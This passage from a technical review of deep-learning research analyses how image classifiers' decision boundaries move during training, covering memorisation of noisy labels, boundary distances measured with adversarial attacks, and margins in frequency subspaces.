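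### What the boundary adds to the accuracy curves

Arpit and colleagues concluded that networks learn simple patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. The evidence for this order comes mainly from accuracy. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calculates that replacing 80% of the labels in a ten-class dataset with random ones changes only 72% of all labels, because some of the random labels are right by chance. Of the truck images, 28% still have the label "truck" and about 8% have each of the other nine labels. A network that learns what trucks have in common will therefore classify new trucks accurately before it can reproduce its training labels. The early peak in validation accuracy fits this account.

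The critical sample ratio alone would not show this order. It rises even with real labels, so a rising ratio is not a sign of memorisation. A low ratio early in training may only mean that the network has learned little, because a network that gives every image the same answer has a ratio of zero. The ratio does show that the boundary comes very close to more of the validation images later in training. One would expect this if the network has to make a "cat" region around a truck mislabelled as a cat, since other trucks may then lie near the edge of that region.

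The evidence that the early patterns are shared across images is also stronger than the evidence that they are simple. Validation accuracy shows that the patterns work on new images. To judge how simple they are, Arpit and colleagues relied on the critical sample ratio, which measures how many images lie near a decision boundary and is therefore only indirect evidence of simplicity.

Another of their experiments supports the claim about shared patterns without using the boundary. They trained a network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it almost always classified many examples correctly and almost always misclassified others. With random inputs, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. With random labels, the differences were larger, which suggests the networks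 found some shared patterns there too.

Arpit and colleagues also tested ways to limit memorisation on CIFAR-10. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, was the most effective single method, and adding adversarial training on points found by their search made it more effective. The combination made random labels harder to fit without reducing validation accuracy on real data. This result is consistent with the idea that memorisation needs a boundary close to the training images, but they did not test adversarial training without dropout.

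A high ratio may have a cause other than memorisation. *Regularization via Structural Label Smoothing* (2020) reports the ratio for clusters of training images from three datasets, using a MobileNet-v2 network. Clusters with a higher ratio had a larger gap between test and training error, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.80. But the ratio also correlated, at 0.71 to 0.85, with an estimate of the errors that even the best possible classifier would make. The boundary may therefore lie close to these images because their classes overlap.

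### How much a linear classifier explains

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, studied the order of learning by measuring how much of a network's performance a linear classifier could explain at each point in training. They did not perturb any inputs.

Their measure uses mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Let Y be the true label, F the network's answer and L the linear classifier's answer. I(F;Y) is the information that F gives about Y, and I(F;Y|L) is the information that F adds when L is already known. The difference,

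μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L),

is the part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains.

If two classifiers are each right 75% of the time on two equally common classes, with errors split evenly between the classes, each gives 0.19 bits of information about the label. A perfect classifier would give 1 bit. If the two always agree, either one explains 100% of the other's performance. If they make their errors independently, the second adds 0.14 bits to the first, so the first explains about 24% of the second's performance. Even independent classifiers overlap because both are better than chance. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore compared each linear classifier with a baseline that had the same accuracy but made its errors at random.

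They trained small convolutional networks on three image tasks and a fully connected network on a synthetic task, using stochastic gradient descent without regularisation. The table gives the shares at the first step where the network performed as well as the linear classifier.

| Task | Accuracy of the best linear classifier | Share explained by the linear classifier | Share explained by the random baseline |
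|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first five or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic data in 100 dimensions | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

These shares come from the appendix. The main text gives 0.80 and 0.31 for the task with the first and last five classes, but this looks like a mistake. A baseline with only 58% accuracy should explain about 2.5% of the performance of an equally accurate classifier, which is consistent with the appendix's 0.02.

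Nakkiran and colleagues wrote that a linear classifier explains almost all of the early gains, but 20% to 26% of the performance remained unexplained by the end of this phase. The most striking result, 0.74 against 0.02, comes from a comparison that favours agreement. Many linear classifiers do about equally well on that task, so the group trained one to imitate the network at that step.

The amount explained then levelled off and did not fall even after the networks had fitted all their training data. They kept what the linear classifier could explain and added to it. The group found a similar pattern with an 18-layer network and simpler convolutional networks of two, four and six layers, although the phases were less distinct for the larger two.

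The early decision boundary can still be nonlinear. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small network on points that lay almost along a line, with labels from a linear classifier and 10% label noise. After a few hundred steps, a linear classifier still accounted well for the network's predictions, but the boundary was very curved away from the training points. An adversarial search explores that space, so it can find a complicated boundary close to real images even when the network's predictions on the images themselves follow a simple rule.

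A network's initial weights also affect how well it performs on new data after training. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a network from two sets of initial weights that both gave 88% training accuracy. One set came from 100 steps of ordinary training, and the other from fitting the data together with extra, randomly labelled points. Starting from the second set, the network went on to fit its training data but did not improve on new data.

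### Later tests of the order

Recent experiments have tracked the mislabelled examples themselves, which gives more direct evidence than a peak in validation accuracy. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports that fully connected networks classified most mislabelled examples correctly before learning the wrong labels. The networks were trained with Adam on data with 20% to 80% of the labels corrupted. At epoch 5, they gave the correct label for 96% of the corrupted examples at the lowest noise level and 83% at the highest, and had memorised no more than 3% of the wrong labels. Test accuracy peaked between epochs 3 and 6. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12 and was half complete by epochs 18 to 23.

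*Reason to Rote* (2025) reports the same order in language models trained on arithmetic problems, some of which were labelled with wrong answers. By step 4,000, the models answered nearly all the mislabelled problems correctly, and they learned the wrong answers only later. At the end of training they still solved new problems almost perfectly, so memorisation does not always reduce accuracy on new data.

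*Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found the opposite order when each update used the whole training set instead of a small random batch. In two-layer networks that learned modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, accuracy rose on wrong labels before it rose on correct ones. The gap was larger when fewer labels were wrong. A three-layer network trained on MNIST behaved similarly. The paper proposes that a wrong label can contribute a stronger gradient than a correct one.

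Arpit et al. and Nakkiran et al. used stochastic gradient descent, so the new result limits their conclusion but doesn't contradict their experiments. The result also matters for training with noisy labels, where many methods assume that examples with a low loss are probably labelled correctly (*ChronoSelect*, 2025). If a network fits the wrong labels first, these methods would select mislabelled examples.

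*Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks first learn differences between class averages, then how pairs of input values vary together, and only later more complex statistics. It also suggests that this apparent preference for simple patterns may be a preference for frequent ones, which are often simple in natural data. Experiments with random labels cannot separate these two explanations, because a pattern shared by thousands of images is both more frequent and simpler than a list of individual exceptions.

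*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between the length of a rule and the number of bits needed to record what it gets wrong. Suppose one rule takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty per label, while another takes 1,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The longer rule takes 900 more bits but saves 0.4 bits per label, so it gives the shorter total description only with more than 2,250 examples. As the amount of training data grew, networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts. In this account, the simple feature may be a misleading shortcut, such as a background that usually appears with one class. High validation accuracy early in training would not rule this out if the validation images contain the same shortcut.

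## Ordinary image classifiers: the boundary moves towards the data

Arpit and colleagues counted the images within a tiny, fixed distance of the boundary. Mickisch and colleagues instead estimated each image's distance to the boundary after every epoch, so they could follow the boundary even while it was far from most images. They trained convolutional and fully connected networks with cross-entropy loss on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and used DeepFool to estimate distances in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. Their main example is a convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, which they followed for 40 epochs using 1,000 random training and 1,000 random test images.

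### The average distance after each epoch

Before training, the images lay very close to the decision boundary. Their average distance from it rose sharply during the first epoch, then declined, quickly at first and more slowly later. The pattern was the same in both norms, and training and test images had similar averages. Mickisch and colleagues plotted these averages but gave no values in the text. They also reported that the pattern continued when they trained for longer.

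On MNIST, a dense network reached almost zero error within a few epochs, and the average distance from the data to its decision boundary fell slightly but visibly after the first epoch. The group reports the same trend for CIFAR-10 but leaves discussion of those results and the network architectures to a future version of the paper. The published evidence is therefore strongest for two datasets of small greyscale images.

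A random linear classifier gives a rough idea of why the boundary starts so close to the images. With no bias term, the distance from an image x to the boundary is |w·x| / ‖w‖, which equals the length of x times |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between x and w. For a 784-pixel Fashion-MNIST image and a random w, |cos θ| averages about 0.03, so the boundary is about 3% of the image's length away. For a trained digit classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated the distance at 20% of the image's length. Training turns w towards the differences between classes, which moves the boundary away from typical images.

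The boundary therefore "moves closer" relative to its position after one epoch, not before training. Mickisch and colleagues measured only between epochs, and one epoch of Fashion-MNIST covers 60,000 images, or 469 updates in batches of 128. The real peak in distance could have come well before the first measurement or some time after it.

They also found a strong negative correlation between average distance and accuracy. This is weak evidence that improving accuracy reduces distance, because any quantity that falls steadily during training will correlate negatively with one that rises.

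### Misclassified images

Mickisch and colleagues plotted how far correctly and incorrectly classified images were from the decision boundary at epochs 10, 20 and 40. The misclassified images were much closer to the boundary on average, and both groups moved closer as training went on. They suggest that training pushes the boundary towards misclassified images until it passes them, because cross-entropy loss penalises mistakes.

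Most images misclassified after one epoch were also misclassified after the previous one, so this group's average distances to the boundary in neighbouring epochs cover largely the same images. Images that the boundary has just passed are still close to it and lower the average distance for the correctly classified group, but according to Mickisch and colleagues they explain only part of its decline.

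DeepFool looks for the nearest boundary with any other class, so it can't directly test the explanation for the misclassified images. If a network mistakes a shirt for a coat, the nearest boundary might be with "dress", and a shrinking distance to that boundary would not mean that the network was closer to classifying the shirt correctly. A direct test would use an attack that has to reach the correct class.

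### The same networks with adversarial training

Mickisch and colleagues also trained the networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with half the images in each batch replaced by images perturbed by PGD. The average distance to the boundary again jumped in the first epoch. On Fashion-MNIST it then stayed fairly high, with a slight decline that began later than in ordinary training. On MNIST it rose slightly, and the average ℓ2 distance was nearly twice that of the ordinary network. Misclassified images still moved closer to the boundary, while correctly classified images stayed about as far from it or moved farther away.

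The PGD attack limited changes in the ℓ∞ norm, so the gain in ℓ2 distance was not guaranteed. If a boundary is at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1 from a 784-pixel image, its ℓ2 distance can be anywhere from 0.1, when the boundary depends on only one pixel, to 2.8.

### Capacity and overfitting

The distance may decline because the networks lack the capacity to both classify accurately and keep the boundary far from the data. Training with cross-entropy loss would then reduce the distance to improve accuracy. Mickisch and colleagues reject this explanation because the same architectures kept larger distances under adversarial training. Their evidence is more convincing on MNIST, where the adversarially trained network also reached nearly optimal test error. Limited capacity could still matter on harder datasets, where adversarial training usually lowers accuracy.

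They also considered overfitting as an explanation, in which a network bends its boundary around individual training images and gets worse on new ones. However, the distances fell during epochs when test error was also falling substantially. They offer no explanation of their own and recommend studying loss functions and training procedures.

A network can improve on test images by learning patterns that small perturbations easily disturb. In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) propose that networks mainly learn robust features first and fragile ones later, which would explain why distance to the boundary and test error fall together. As evidence, they measured the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients at an image and at a slightly perturbed copy. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine fell during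 ordinary training but stayed close to 1 during adversarial training.

A lower cosine means the network has become less linear around its images, which often goes with lower robustness. But the cosine doesn't measure distance to the boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, it is 1 wherever the boundary lies, so this evidence supports the proposed order of learning only indirectly.

### Possible errors in the measurement

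When DeepFool failed, Mickisch and colleagues retried it on noisy copies of the image. The resulting distance is a valid upper bound on the original image's distance to the decision boundary only if it includes the noise, and even then it is probably loose. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 per pixel has an ℓ2 length of about 1.4 on a 784-pixel image, and a perpendicular DeepFool step of length 1 brings the total to about 1.7.

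The paper doesn't make clear whether the averages include the noise or how many images were retried. If the averages include only the DeepFool step and failures became more common late in training, part of the decline could be an artefact.

DeepFool's accuracy may also have changed during training. Brau and colleagues found that it overestimated distances by 22% to 30% on trained networks. If the error were 30% after the first epoch and zero at the end, a boundary that hadn't moved would appear to move 23% closer to the data. An error of this size might account for the small decline on MNIST. Mickisch and colleagues call for checks with other strong attacks and with verification programs.

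They describe the standard errors as small and stable, but this only means that the averages are precise. The standard error for 1,000 images is the standard deviation of the distances divided by about 32, so the distances can still vary greatly between images.

The averages also combine all directions. For example, a linear boundary might be 2 units from a data point if only the first coordinate may change, and 3 units away if only the second may. The shortest distance d satisfies 1/d² = 1/2² + 1/3², so d is 1.66. If the two distances become 5 and 1 later in training, d falls to 0.98. The nearest boundary point is then closer, even though the boundary has moved much farther away in the first direction. Mickisch and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, concluding that training does not move the boundary away from the data in every direction, though it may do so in some.

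### Deeper networks and longer training

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) also tracked DeepFool distances during ordinary training, but found that the distances increased. They studied the period after a network has fitted its training data, which they define as starting when training accuracy reaches 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet.

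| | Mickisch and colleagues | Papyan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with CIFAR-10 results left for later | Seven, including MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
| Networks | Convolutional and dense | VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, all deep convolutional designs |
| Optimiser | Not stated | Stochastic gradient descent with momentum and weight decay |
| Length of training | 40 epochs in the main example | 350 epochs, or 300 for ImageNet |
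| Images measured | 1,000 training and 1,000 test images | 100 test images per dataset and network |
| Measure | Average ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distance | Average ℓ2 distance divided by the image's length |
| Trend | Decline after the first epoch | Rise, mostly after the network has fitted its training data |

The length of training could explain part of the disagreement. After 40 epochs, the Fashion-MNIST network of Mickisch and colleagues had good but not yet competitive error rates, so it may not have reached the period in which Papyan and colleagues saw the rise. But the dense MNIST network had almost no training error, and its boundary still moved closer to the data. The optimisers may also matter. Papyan and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update, and twice cut the learning rate tenfold during training. They also tried many learning rates for each dataset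 and network and kept the run with the best final test error. Neither group tested which of these choices changes the trend.

The size of the rise varied greatly across the 21 combinations of dataset and network. Between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch, the relative distance grew by a median of 0.025 but a mean of 0.245, so the ten largest gains must average at least 0.49, or about half the length of an image. That is large compared with the 0.2 that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured for a digit classifier, though the comparison is rough because Papyan and colleagues standardised their images. Gains this large need checking with a second attack, because growing logits can also make the distance appear to rise late in training.

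Papyan and colleagues connect the rise to neural collapse, in which the last hidden layer's outputs for training images of the same class gather around a single point, and the points for different classes spread out symmetrically. However, *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (2023) reports that adversarial training produced strong neural collapse while TRADES, another method for training robust networks, produced none, so a network can become robust without collapsing. Other groups, including Fahradyan and colleagues, have since reported gains in robustness very late in training.

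Batch normalisation is unlikely to explain the rise, since Benz and colleagues found that it makes trained networks less robust. They trained networks with and without it, then attacked them with PGD and with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses differences between logits. The table gives results for ResNet-50 under input changes with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.25.

| Dataset | Batch normalisation | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under Carlini–Wagner |
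|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 92.2% | 29.2% | 17.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 95.6% | 9.2% | 8.7% |
| ImageNet | No | 71.6% | 28.0% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet | Yes | 76.5% | 19.5% | 20.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the two networks differ by 20 percentage points under PGD but by 8 under the Carlini–Wagner attack. PGD evidently missed many adversarial inputs for the network without batch normalisation. The effect appears under both attacks, but using PGD alone would have overstated it.

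A theorem by Ennadir, Lutzeyer and colleagues (2025), in *If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization*, might seem to favour a decline in robustness. They limit how much a perturbation can change the output of a graph neural network, which classifies items linked in a network, and extend the result to deep networks in general. In the version for graph convolutional networks, each layer multiplies the limit by

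2^t ‖W₀‖ + 2^(t+1) ‖W*‖,

where t is the number of epochs, W₀ is the layer's initial weights and W* is the weights towards which training converges. The limit grows with t, and the group reads this as greater vulnerability with longer training. However, it is only an upper limit. If the weights really converge to W*, the network's sensitivity settles at a fixed value while the limit keeps growing. Their measure of risk is also the size of the change in the output, which can increase tenfold when the logits do, even if the boundary stays still. The theorem therefore doesn't predict which way the boundary moves.

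A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, on each of which it computes a single affine function. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports that during training on MNIST, the distance from an input to the edge of its region first increased rapidly and then decreased more slowly. These edges are distinct from the decision boundary, but the decision boundary can bend only at them. Smaller regions therefore allow it to wind more tightly around the data, although a flat decision boundary can also cross many regions.

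### Pictures of the boundary during training

In *The Vanishing Decision Boundary Complexity and the Strong First Component*, Yao (2022) trained three deep convolutional networks (VGG19, ResNet18 and DLA) on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with stochastic gradient descent, and drew the boundary between cats and dogs at several checkpoints. The pictures show the boundary in the space of the network's features, which are the numbers its last hidden layer computes for each image (512 in VGG19).

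Yao used principal component analysis to plot the training images' features in two dimensions. The first axis is the direction in which the features vary most, and the second is the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation. To colour a point in this plane, he averaged the full feature vectors of the training images nearest to it and applied the network's last layer to the average.

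When VGG19 had a training accuracy of about 99.5%, the picture showed blurred, irregular regions where cats and dogs overlapped. At 100%, a nearly straight line separated them. The first principal component grew during training, and by the end it alone was enough to classify every training image correctly in all three networks. VGG19 depended on it more than the other two. Yao also found that the classes that overlapped most at the earlier checkpoints were those the finished network confused most often on test images.

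Yao observed the two classes separating, rather than a curved boundary becoming straight. The last layer is linear, so the boundary between cats and dogs is flat in the 512-dimensional feature space at every checkpoint. Linearity also means that the score of an average feature vector is the average of the individual scores, so each colour in the picture reflects the average cat-versus-dog score of nearby training images. The irregular regions appear where the two classes mix in the plane, and they vanish when the classes separate.

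Neural collapse would also explain the strong first component. If all cat images had one feature vector and all dog images another, all the variation would lie along the line between the two, so a single component would capture it. Ten collapsed classes would need nine components. The result therefore applies to a pair of classes and does not mean that one direction distinguishes all ten.

Yao's pictures are compatible with a boundary that moves closer to images in pixel space. Suppose an image's features lie 10 units from the flat boundary, and a pixel change of length 1 can move them up to 50 units towards it. The boundary is then about 10/50 = 0.2 away in pixel space. If the feature distance later doubles to 20 but the same size of pixel change can move the features up to 200 units, the pixel distance falls to about 0.1. The classes look better separated in the picture, but a smaller pixel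 change can now alter the predicted class.

Projecting a space onto a plane causes further distortions. Paiton and colleagues point out that distances change and that distant points can land on the same spot, so a point in the plane doesn't correspond to a unique input. Yao repeated the procedure for each checkpoint, so the axes can change between pictures even if the boundary doesn't.

Paiton and colleagues avoid these problems by taking a two-dimensional slice through pixel space, which preserves distances within the slice. In a random slice through a CIFAR-10 image, a flat boundary typically appears about 40 times as far away as it really is, so they choose slices that contain an adversarial direction.

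## Which directions the boundary is close in, and what that says about features

The average distances in the previous section combine all directions, so a newly learned feature can leave them almost unchanged. Take an image with only two values, x = (2, 1), and a linear classifier with weights (1, 0) and no bias. The boundary is 2 away, and changing the second value alone can't reach it. If training brings the second value into use and the weights become (1, 1), the score at x rises from 2 to 3, but the distance to the boundary rises only from 2 to 3/√2, or about 2.12.

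| Weights | Bias | Distance in any direction | Changing only the first value | Changing only the second value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 | no boundary |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2.12 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | 1.41 | 2 | 2 |

Between the first two rows, the total distance changes by 6%, while a boundary appears along the second axis. Between the last two rows, the total distance and both directional margins fall by a third. The ratio between the margins stays the same because the classifier still weights the two values equally. This ratio is therefore more informative about features than the overall level of the margins.

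For a linear classifier, the directional margin in a subspace S is |f(x)| / ‖P_S w‖, where P_S w is the part of w that lies in S. In *Hold me tight!*, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues extended the measurement to deep networks with a version of DeepFool that keeps every step inside S. They chose DeepFool because, in their experience, slower attacks usually find very similar perturbations. DeepFool tends to overestimate distances, and may do so more in subspaces where the gradient is weak, because it then takes long steps based on a linear approximation that holds only near the current point.

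### One feature among 99 directions of noise

The group began with artificial data in which they knew the feature. Each point had 100 coordinates and one of two labels. One direction, u₁, determined the label, and the other 99 contained only Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. A random rotation kept u₁ from lining up with any single coordinate. The group trained a fully connected network with ten hidden layers of 500 neurons on 10,000 points for 500 epochs, and it classified every test point correctly. For comparison, they trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) on the same kind of data. The table gives ℓ2 margins for 1,000 points.

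| Directions allowed | Network, 5th percentile | Network, median | Network, 95th percentile | Logistic regression, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The feature u₁ | 1.74 | 2.50 | 3.22 | 2.49 |
| All 99 noise directions | 4.85 | 12.36 | 31.60 | 38.3 |
| 3 noise directions | 30.68 | 102.0 | 229.5 | 193.0 |
| 3 random directions | 17.21 | 27.90 | 80.61 | 12.1 |

The network's boundary was about five times as far away in the noise directions as along the feature. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues call the network approximately invariant to the noise, but it is less invariant than the logistic regression. A well-chosen change in the noise directions flips the network's answer when it is only slightly longer than the noise in a typical point, which has a length of about 10. If the network were linear, its median distances would mean that ‖w‖² in the noise directions was about 4% of its value along u₁,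 compared with 0.4% for the logistic regression.

Even a linear classifier has a boundary at a finite distance in the noise directions, because noise correlates slightly with the labels by chance in any finite training set. The group proved this for a linear classifier after one step of gradient descent. If ξ is the margin along the feature divided by the margin in a noise subspace of S dimensions, then

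ξ² ~ (σ² / (Nε²)) · χ²_S,

where N is the number of training points, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, ε is the size of the feature, and χ²_S is the distribution of a sum of S squared standard normal variables. Four times as many training points put the noise boundary twice as far away, relative to the feature boundary, but never remove it. A finite directional margin is therefore not enough to identify a feature.

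The rows of the table also differ in the number of directions they allow. Removing directions from a subspace can only lengthen the shortest perturbation, which explains why the median is 102.0 for 3 noise directions and 12.36 for all 99. A fair comparison needs subspaces of equal size, such as the two with 3 dimensions.

The three random directions gave a much smaller margin than the three noise directions because the random ones overlap with the feature. On average, a random S-dimensional subspace of a D-dimensional space contains a fraction S/D of any vector's squared length. A linear boundary at distance d is therefore about d·√(D/S) away within the subspace. With d = 2.5, D = 100 and S = 3, this distance is about 14, which is close to the logistic regression's 12.1 and about half the network's 27.90.

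Nearly every random subspace overlaps with the feature to a similar extent, so a random set of axes hides the difference between used and unused directions. In the two-value example with weights (1, 0), turning the axes by 45 degrees gives a margin of 2.83 along both, so the margins no longer show that the classifier ignores the second value. When the group used random axes for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the margins also looked alike in every subspace. A researcher therefore needs some idea of where the features lie before measuring.

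Anyone repeating the artificial experiment should check the spacing of the two classes. The published recipe places them at +5 and −5 along u₁, so a boundary halfway between them would be at distance 5 from each point. The measured distance is 2.50, which fits classes that are 5 apart.

### Margins in bands of spatial frequency

For photographs, nobody knows the features in advance, so the group used the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns. In an image of n by n pixels, pattern (i, j) has the value

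cos(πi(2a + 1) / 2n) · cos(πj(2b + 1) / 2n)

at row a and column b, apart from a constant factor. Pattern (0, 0) is uniform brightness. Patterns with small i and j vary slowly across the image, as a sky or a large shape does, and those with large i and j alternate from pixel to pixel. The patterns are at right angles to each other, so the transform preserves all ℓ2 distances.

The group slid a square window along the diagonal of the grid of patterns, from the lowest frequencies to the highest, and measured the margin within each window. For CIFAR-10, the window covered 8 by 8 patterns and moved two places at a time. Across three colour channels, that is 192 of the 3,072 dimensions, or one sixteenth. For ImageNet, it covered 16 by 16 patterns, or 1/196 of the dimensions. By the √(D/S) rule, even a random subspace of the same size would show a margin 4 times the unrestricted distance on CIFAR-10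 and 14 times on ImageNet, so the size of the margins can be compared between windows within one dataset but not between the two datasets.

On MNIST (with LeNet, a small convolutional network) and on ImageNet (with ResNet-50), margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10 (with DenseNet-121), they were fairly even across frequencies. The group concluded that the first two networks rely mainly on low-frequency features and that the CIFAR-10 network uses features at all frequencies. The pattern was nearly the same for training and test images, and other architectures showed similar trends on each dataset.

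The largest margins do not correspond to real images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues plot MNIST margins up to 50, but two 28-by-28 images with pixel values between 0 and 1 can be at most 28 apart. They did not restrict the attack to valid pixel values because they wanted to measure the distance to the boundary. A margin above 28 is best read as a sign that there is no boundary within the range of valid images, and a change from 50 to 100 between checkpoints would mean little.

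### Swapping low and high frequencies

The profiles might come from the networks rather than the data, since a convolutional network could be insensitive to high frequencies whatever it is trained on. To test this, the group reversed the order of each image's DCT coefficients along both axes, which swapped low-frequency and high-frequency content, and trained new networks on the altered images. The operation is reversible and preserves all distances between images, but the results look nothing like photographs.

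The margins moved with the content, so on MNIST and ImageNet the boundary was now close at high frequencies and far at low ones. The CIFAR-10 profile changed little, as expected, because the original was nearly even across frequencies. Accuracy fell less than the strange appearance of the images might suggest.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy with original images | Accuracy with swapped frequencies |
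|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 99.35% | 99.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-19 | 89.39% | 87.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 88.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 91.19% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 68.12% |

This is good evidence that the data largely determine the profile. The comparison is best controlled on MNIST, where both networks had the same training settings. For ImageNet, the group compared a downloaded network, whose training settings they did not know, with one they trained themselves and stopped at epoch 68 of a planned 90.

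The new profiles were not exact mirror images of the old ones, which suggests the architecture had some influence. A fully connected network with Gaussian initial weights has no preferred directions, so rotating all its training data should, on average, just rotate its boundary. A convolutional network processes neighbouring pixels together and lacks this symmetry.

### Removing the high frequencies

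Swapping moves features without removing any, so the group next removed some. They kept only the lowest 16 by 16 frequencies of each CIFAR-10 image, a quarter of the total, and trained networks on these low-pass images. If features in the data had caused the small margins in high-frequency directions, those margins should no longer be small once the features are gone.

When a DenseNet-121 was trained only on low-pass images, its median margin at high frequencies became very large, on a plot whose axis runs to 200. The original network's margins were around 5 or less. However, 5% of test images still had a margin of 5.05 or less in the highest-frequency window for the low-pass network.

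The supplement gives accuracies for three architectures.

| Network | Trained and tested on original images | Trained on original, tested on low-pass | Trained on low-pass, tested on original |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 61.40% | 85.16% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 46.99% | 85.47% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 27.45% | 89.67% |

Training without high frequencies lowered accuracy on the original test images by only 3 to 5 percentage points, so most of the information these networks need is available at low frequencies. A network trained on the original images still relies on high frequencies enough to fail often without them. The 27.45% accuracy in the main text is the most extreme of the three cases. VGG-19 kept more than twice that accuracy, although the group describes the margin profiles of different architectures as similar. Networks with similarly shaped profiles can evidently differ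 greatly in how much they rely on a frequency band.

A large margin can mean that a network does not use a feature, even though the feature is present in the data. In the opposite experiment on MNIST, the group removed the lowest 14 by 14 frequencies and trained a ResNet-18 on what was left. It reached 98.71% accuracy on test images filtered in the same way, and its margins grew at low frequencies. High frequencies therefore contain enough information to classify almost all the digits, yet a ResNet-18 trained on ordinary MNIST has large margins there and classifies only 15.73% of the high-frequency images correctly.

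### Following the boundary as the data change

In two experiments, the group measured the same network before and after changing its training data, which is the closest they came to studying checkpoints. In one, they took the DenseNet-121 trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and trained it for a few more epochs on only low-pass images, with a small learning rate. The boundary moved farther away in high-frequency directions, and the network became invariant to them, like the network trained on low-pass images from the start. The fine-tuned network's test accuracy was 90.79%, compared with 89.67% for the one trained from scratch.

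The other experiment tested whether a lost boundary can return. A DenseNet-121 first trained on a mixture of low-pass CIFAR-10 images and high-pass versions that kept only the highest 16 by 16 frequencies. It then trained for 30 epochs on the low-pass images alone, and for another 30 on the mixture.

| Stage | Accuracy on low-pass images | Accuracy on high-pass images | High-frequency boundary near low-pass images |
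|---|---|---|---|
| After training on the mixture | 86.59% | 57.29% | close |
| After 30 epochs on low-pass images | 87.81% | 10.01% | far away |
| After 30 more epochs on the mixture | 86.10% | 59.11% | close again |

An accuracy of 10.01% is chance level for ten classes. Losing an earlier ability during training on new data is called catastrophic forgetting, and here it coincided with the loss of the high-frequency boundary. That boundary had not reduced accuracy on the low-pass images, but it disappeared once the training data no longer contained the features that supported it.

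The reason the boundary receded is less clear, because low-pass images have no high-frequency content to push it away. In a linear classifier, each weight update is a combination of training images, so low-pass images would leave the high-frequency weights unchanged. The boundary could recede in those directions only if the score at x grew or weight decay shrank the unused weights.

Weight decay could have a considerable effect. The learning rate in the 30 low-pass epochs started at no more than 0.05 and fell linearly. If the other settings matched those of the group's CIFAR-10 networks (momentum of 0.9, weight decay of 0.0005 and batches of 128), decay alone would reduce a linear classifier's unused weights to about a quarter, which would put the boundary about four times as far away. Another possible explanation in a convolutional network is that updates from low-pass images alter the filters'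 responses to high frequencies, because each small filter responds to many frequencies at once. The published results don't separate these explanations, but repeating the experiment without weight decay would help.

The experiment also does not establish the order of events within each 30-epoch stage. Accuracy on high-pass images may have collapsed before, while or after the boundary receded. Measuring both after every epoch, or every few hundred updates, could settle this and would directly test whether directional margins show when a network gains or loses a feature.

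### A sudden switch between two features

When two features both separate the classes, the network may use only one, and a tiny change in the data can determine which. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues showed this with another artificial dataset of 10,000 points in 100 dimensions. Along a direction u₁, the two classes lay at +ε and −ε, so a single flat boundary could separate them. Along a second direction u₂, the points lay at every multiple of 10 from −60 to 50, alternating between the classes. The remaining 98 directions contained noise.

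A network needs eleven boundaries to classify by u₂, one in each gap, but every point can be 5 away from the nearest one. It needs only one boundary to classify by u₁, but that boundary can't be more than ε away from both classes at once. The group trained the same kind of deep, fully connected network on versions of the data with different values of ε.

For ε below 0.2, the networks were almost invariant along u₁ and used the alternating pattern. Above about 0.5, they abruptly switched to a simpler rule, separating the classes by u₁ alone. All the networks reached 100% test accuracy, so the switch did not show up in accuracy, but it greatly reduced robustness by moving the nearest boundary from about 5 away to about 0.5 or less.

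The result did not depend on the random seed. Adding weight decay of 0.001 did not lead the networks to the linear solution at smaller ε either, because it kept them from fitting the data, and their training accuracy stayed at 50%. The group hypothesizes that training tends to find solutions in which straight lines can connect points of the same class without crossing a boundary, and that such solutions become easy to find near ε = 0.5. They leave open whether other biases could produce the same switch.

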